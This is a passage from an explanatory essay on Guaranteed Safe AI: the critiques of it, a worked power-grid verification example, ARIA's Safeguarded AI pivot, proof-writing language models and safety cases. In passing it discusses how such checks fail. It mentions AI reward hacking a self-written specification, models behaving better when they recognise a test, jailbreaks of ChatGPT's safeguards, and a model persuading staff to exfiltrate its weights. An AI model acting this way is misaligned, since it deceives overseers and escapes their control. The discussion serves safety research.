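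A commenter objected that Dickson had attacked an inflated version of the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the much narrower goal of synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper does include both goals, and Dickson's argument defeats only the broad one. Comparing an order with a fixed list of forbidden sequences takes only ordinary software, which engineers can prove correct for every possible order. The proof does not cover sequences missing from the list, including dangerous ones that nobody has identified yet.

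Hatfield-Dodds objected more generally that a world model only moves the difficulty, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time listing specific threats and examining each one. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for his feedback on the proposal.

Young raises a theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that attempts to specify correct behavior face fundamental limits. The paper reports that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. The problems Reluplex solves are also NP-complete, so NP-completeness alone does not rule out useful results.

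### The defenders' replies

One of Dickson's charges was that advocates hope for proofs of a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé pointed out in response that the specification itself may allow a small probability of harm.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal with sixteen others, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model does not have to be exact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen. A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature, and a proof that relies on it needs no complete measurement of the starting conditions. She also proposes a monitor that detects when reality departs from the model and hands control to a cautious backup.

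Ammann's own example shows how hard soundness is to achieve. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it may not cover every possible bounce, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody has a certified bound on its error.

Commenters questioned her about modeling people. One asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or of a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. Another called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because a proof of this kind is conditional and the monitor checks its conditions, as in the introspection that Seshia and colleagues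 proposed. The question about psychology is much harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviors and requiring safety for all of them, which raises the old problem of the pedestrian who may jump in front of the car at any moment.

They also offer a general argument that good enough models must be possible. An AI system could endanger humanity only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument shows at most that some accurate model could exist. The dangerous system's own model might be a neural network that nobody can audit, and that model needs to be right only about the plan the system chooses, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

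### A power grid, step by step

One use ARIA has in mind is balancing an electricity grid. When a power station fails on a 50 Hz grid, the remaining generators slow down, which lowers the frequency. In a simplified model, the frequency falls by 50P/(2K) Hz every second, where P is the lost power in gigawatts and K is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds.

Suppose an AI system proposes every half hour which power stations to run. Φ requires that the frequency never drop below 49.5 Hz. The world model E allows the grid to lose at most 1.2 GW at once, and assumes that batteries replace the lost power after 2 seconds. The drop is then

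2 × 50 × 1.2/(2K) = 60/K

which is at most 0.5 Hz if K is at least 120. The verifier accepts a plan with K = 150, where the frequency drops to 49.6 Hz. It rejects a cheaper plan with more solar power and K = 100, where it would drop to 49.4 Hz. This check covers every plan the AI system could propose, however large its network and whatever its reasons. That is the strength of the approach.

The guarantee holds only for losses within E. If two stations fail together and the grid loses 1.8 GW, a plan with K = 120 lets the frequency drop to 49.25 Hz. The engineers could widen E to cover losses of 3 GW, but then K would have to be at least 300, and the grid would have to keep far more generators spinning.

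People are harder to include in the model. Suppose 2 million electric cars can each draw 7 kW. If they all started charging in the same second, demand would jump by 14 GW, which has the same effect as losing that much supply. No law of physics forbids this, so a strictly sound model has to allow it, and K would have to be 1,400. No realistic plan would pass. The engineers will instead assume that drivers never act together on that scale and estimate the limit from past behavior, so the proof will depend on statistics about people. A popular new app that starts charging whenever the price drops could make the estimate wrong overnight.

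Φ is also incomplete, because a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a district, including its hospital, to keep the frequency up. An engineer can add a rule about hospitals, but it will not protect a patient who depends on a ventilator at home. Harm to the people connected to the grid is harder to specify than frequency because it is not a physical quantity.

Dickson's point about inspection also applies. If worn batteries take 3 seconds to respond instead of 2, the frequency drops to 49.25 Hz at K = 120, even though the proof is correct. Only tests of the actual batteries can reveal the slower response. The verifier is still useful because it blocks a class of bad plans and gives the engineers a short list of assumptions to monitor.

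### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA backed the idea with a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks its outputs. ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this.

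In November 2025 ARIA stopped that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. The money went to open-source tools for modeling and proof.

ARIA then canceled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid advances in AI had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper plan depended on that hypothesis, because a verifier between an AI system and the world protects people only if nobody can use an equally powerful system without one. If attackers have such systems, defenders need software that withstands their attacks.

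Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her new plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027. By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams are to work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each system.

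This brought the program close to where formal methods had already succeeded. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, managed DARPA's HACMS program. Ammann cites the verified software from HACMS, which withstood hired attackers even on a manned helicopter. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not concede that world models are infeasible. Grids, supply chains and clinical trials remain among its later goals. Still, the new focus avoids the hardest objections, because a firewall's environment consists mostly of other machines, and "only the holder of the key can read the message" is a much easier specification Φ to write than "nobody comes to harm".

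### Proofs written by machines

The new plan depends on language models that write proofs. The kernel, a small trusted program inside a proof assistant, checks every step, so it does not matter whether a person or an unreliable AI system wrote the proof. Dalrymple told ARIA that this kind of feedback is much harder for a model to "reward hack" than ordinary tests. A program can pass ten tests by storing the ten answers, but a proof has to hold for all inputs.

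Some tasks come with a ready-made specification. When a model translates an old C program into a safer language, the specification Φ can require the two programs to behave identically. Dalrymple and colleagues list this among their nearest-term applications but note that general cases remain unsolved. The translation will also preserve any mistake in the old program's intended behavior.

For physical systems, AI can search for certificates, which are hard to find but easier to check. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number falls at every step, the system settles down. For example, if a controller halves an aircraft's distance x from the centerline at each step, one line of algebra proves that x² falls to a quarter of its previous value. People may be unable to write such a function for a complicated system, so researchers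 train a neural network to supply one. A verifier must then check that network, which is usually small.

There is less evidence about how far costs have fallen. Ammann's plan cites an AI system that reimplemented a 16,000-line software package in 2026, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. That result and the quick AI-assisted development of the verifier Vibecheck are both about writing code. For proof itself, the plan cites a system that reached the level of the mathematical olympiads, in work published in November 2025. ARIA assumes in its call for proposals that AI will make otherwise impractical proofs possible, but gives no measured cost per line of verified code. Ammann lists how fast the method can spread beyond cybersecurity as an open question.

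If the specification and the model of the environment take a tenth of the work in a project, automating the proofs can reduce the total work by at most a factor of ten. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in those two parts, so her program also funds tools that help people audit specifications. Suppose an AI system must write a program that sorts a list and prove that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the kernel will accept the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. If the AI system also writes Φ, reward hacking can move from the program into Φ.

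Machine-written proofs are also little help in verifying large neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can handle. One way around this is to replace the network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described extracting the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers, turning it into code and proving it correct for all numbers. He called it a toy example. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and nobody has an exact Φ for most of those tasks.

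### Safety cases for large models

Developers of large models can make a different kind of argument, called a safety case, which has the same form as DARPA's assurance cases. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be responsible for making one when a system passes certain thresholds of risk or capability. They would accept empirical evidence, theory or both, as long as the result is quantitative. Tegmark goes further and would outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law already bans untested drugs.

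Testing a model has the same statistical limit as road-testing self-driving cars. If a model answers a million test questions without a dangerous reply, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million replies are dangerous. At a billion questions a day, that still allows about 3,000 dangerous replies daily. The claim also holds only if users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and attackers ask different ones. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better during it.

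Several safeguards can strengthen the case if they fail independently. Two independent filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 will together miss one in a million. But the second filter adds no protection against a trick that gets past both, so the developer has to show by experiment that the filters seldom fail together.

A formal guarantee can support individual claims in such a case. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot copy itself to an outside computer. Engineers could prove that the software around the model never opens a connection to an unlisted address, whatever the model outputs. The proof would not cover an employee whom the model persuades to carry the files out, so the developer would also need other evidence, such as tests of staff procedures. The proof must also apply to the system that is actually running, and Dickson thinks outsiders cannot confirm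 this over the internet. Ammann's 2026 plan treats this as a research problem. A regulator who receives a company's safety case needs good reason to believe that its proofs apply to the product, but the company may not want to reveal how the product works.
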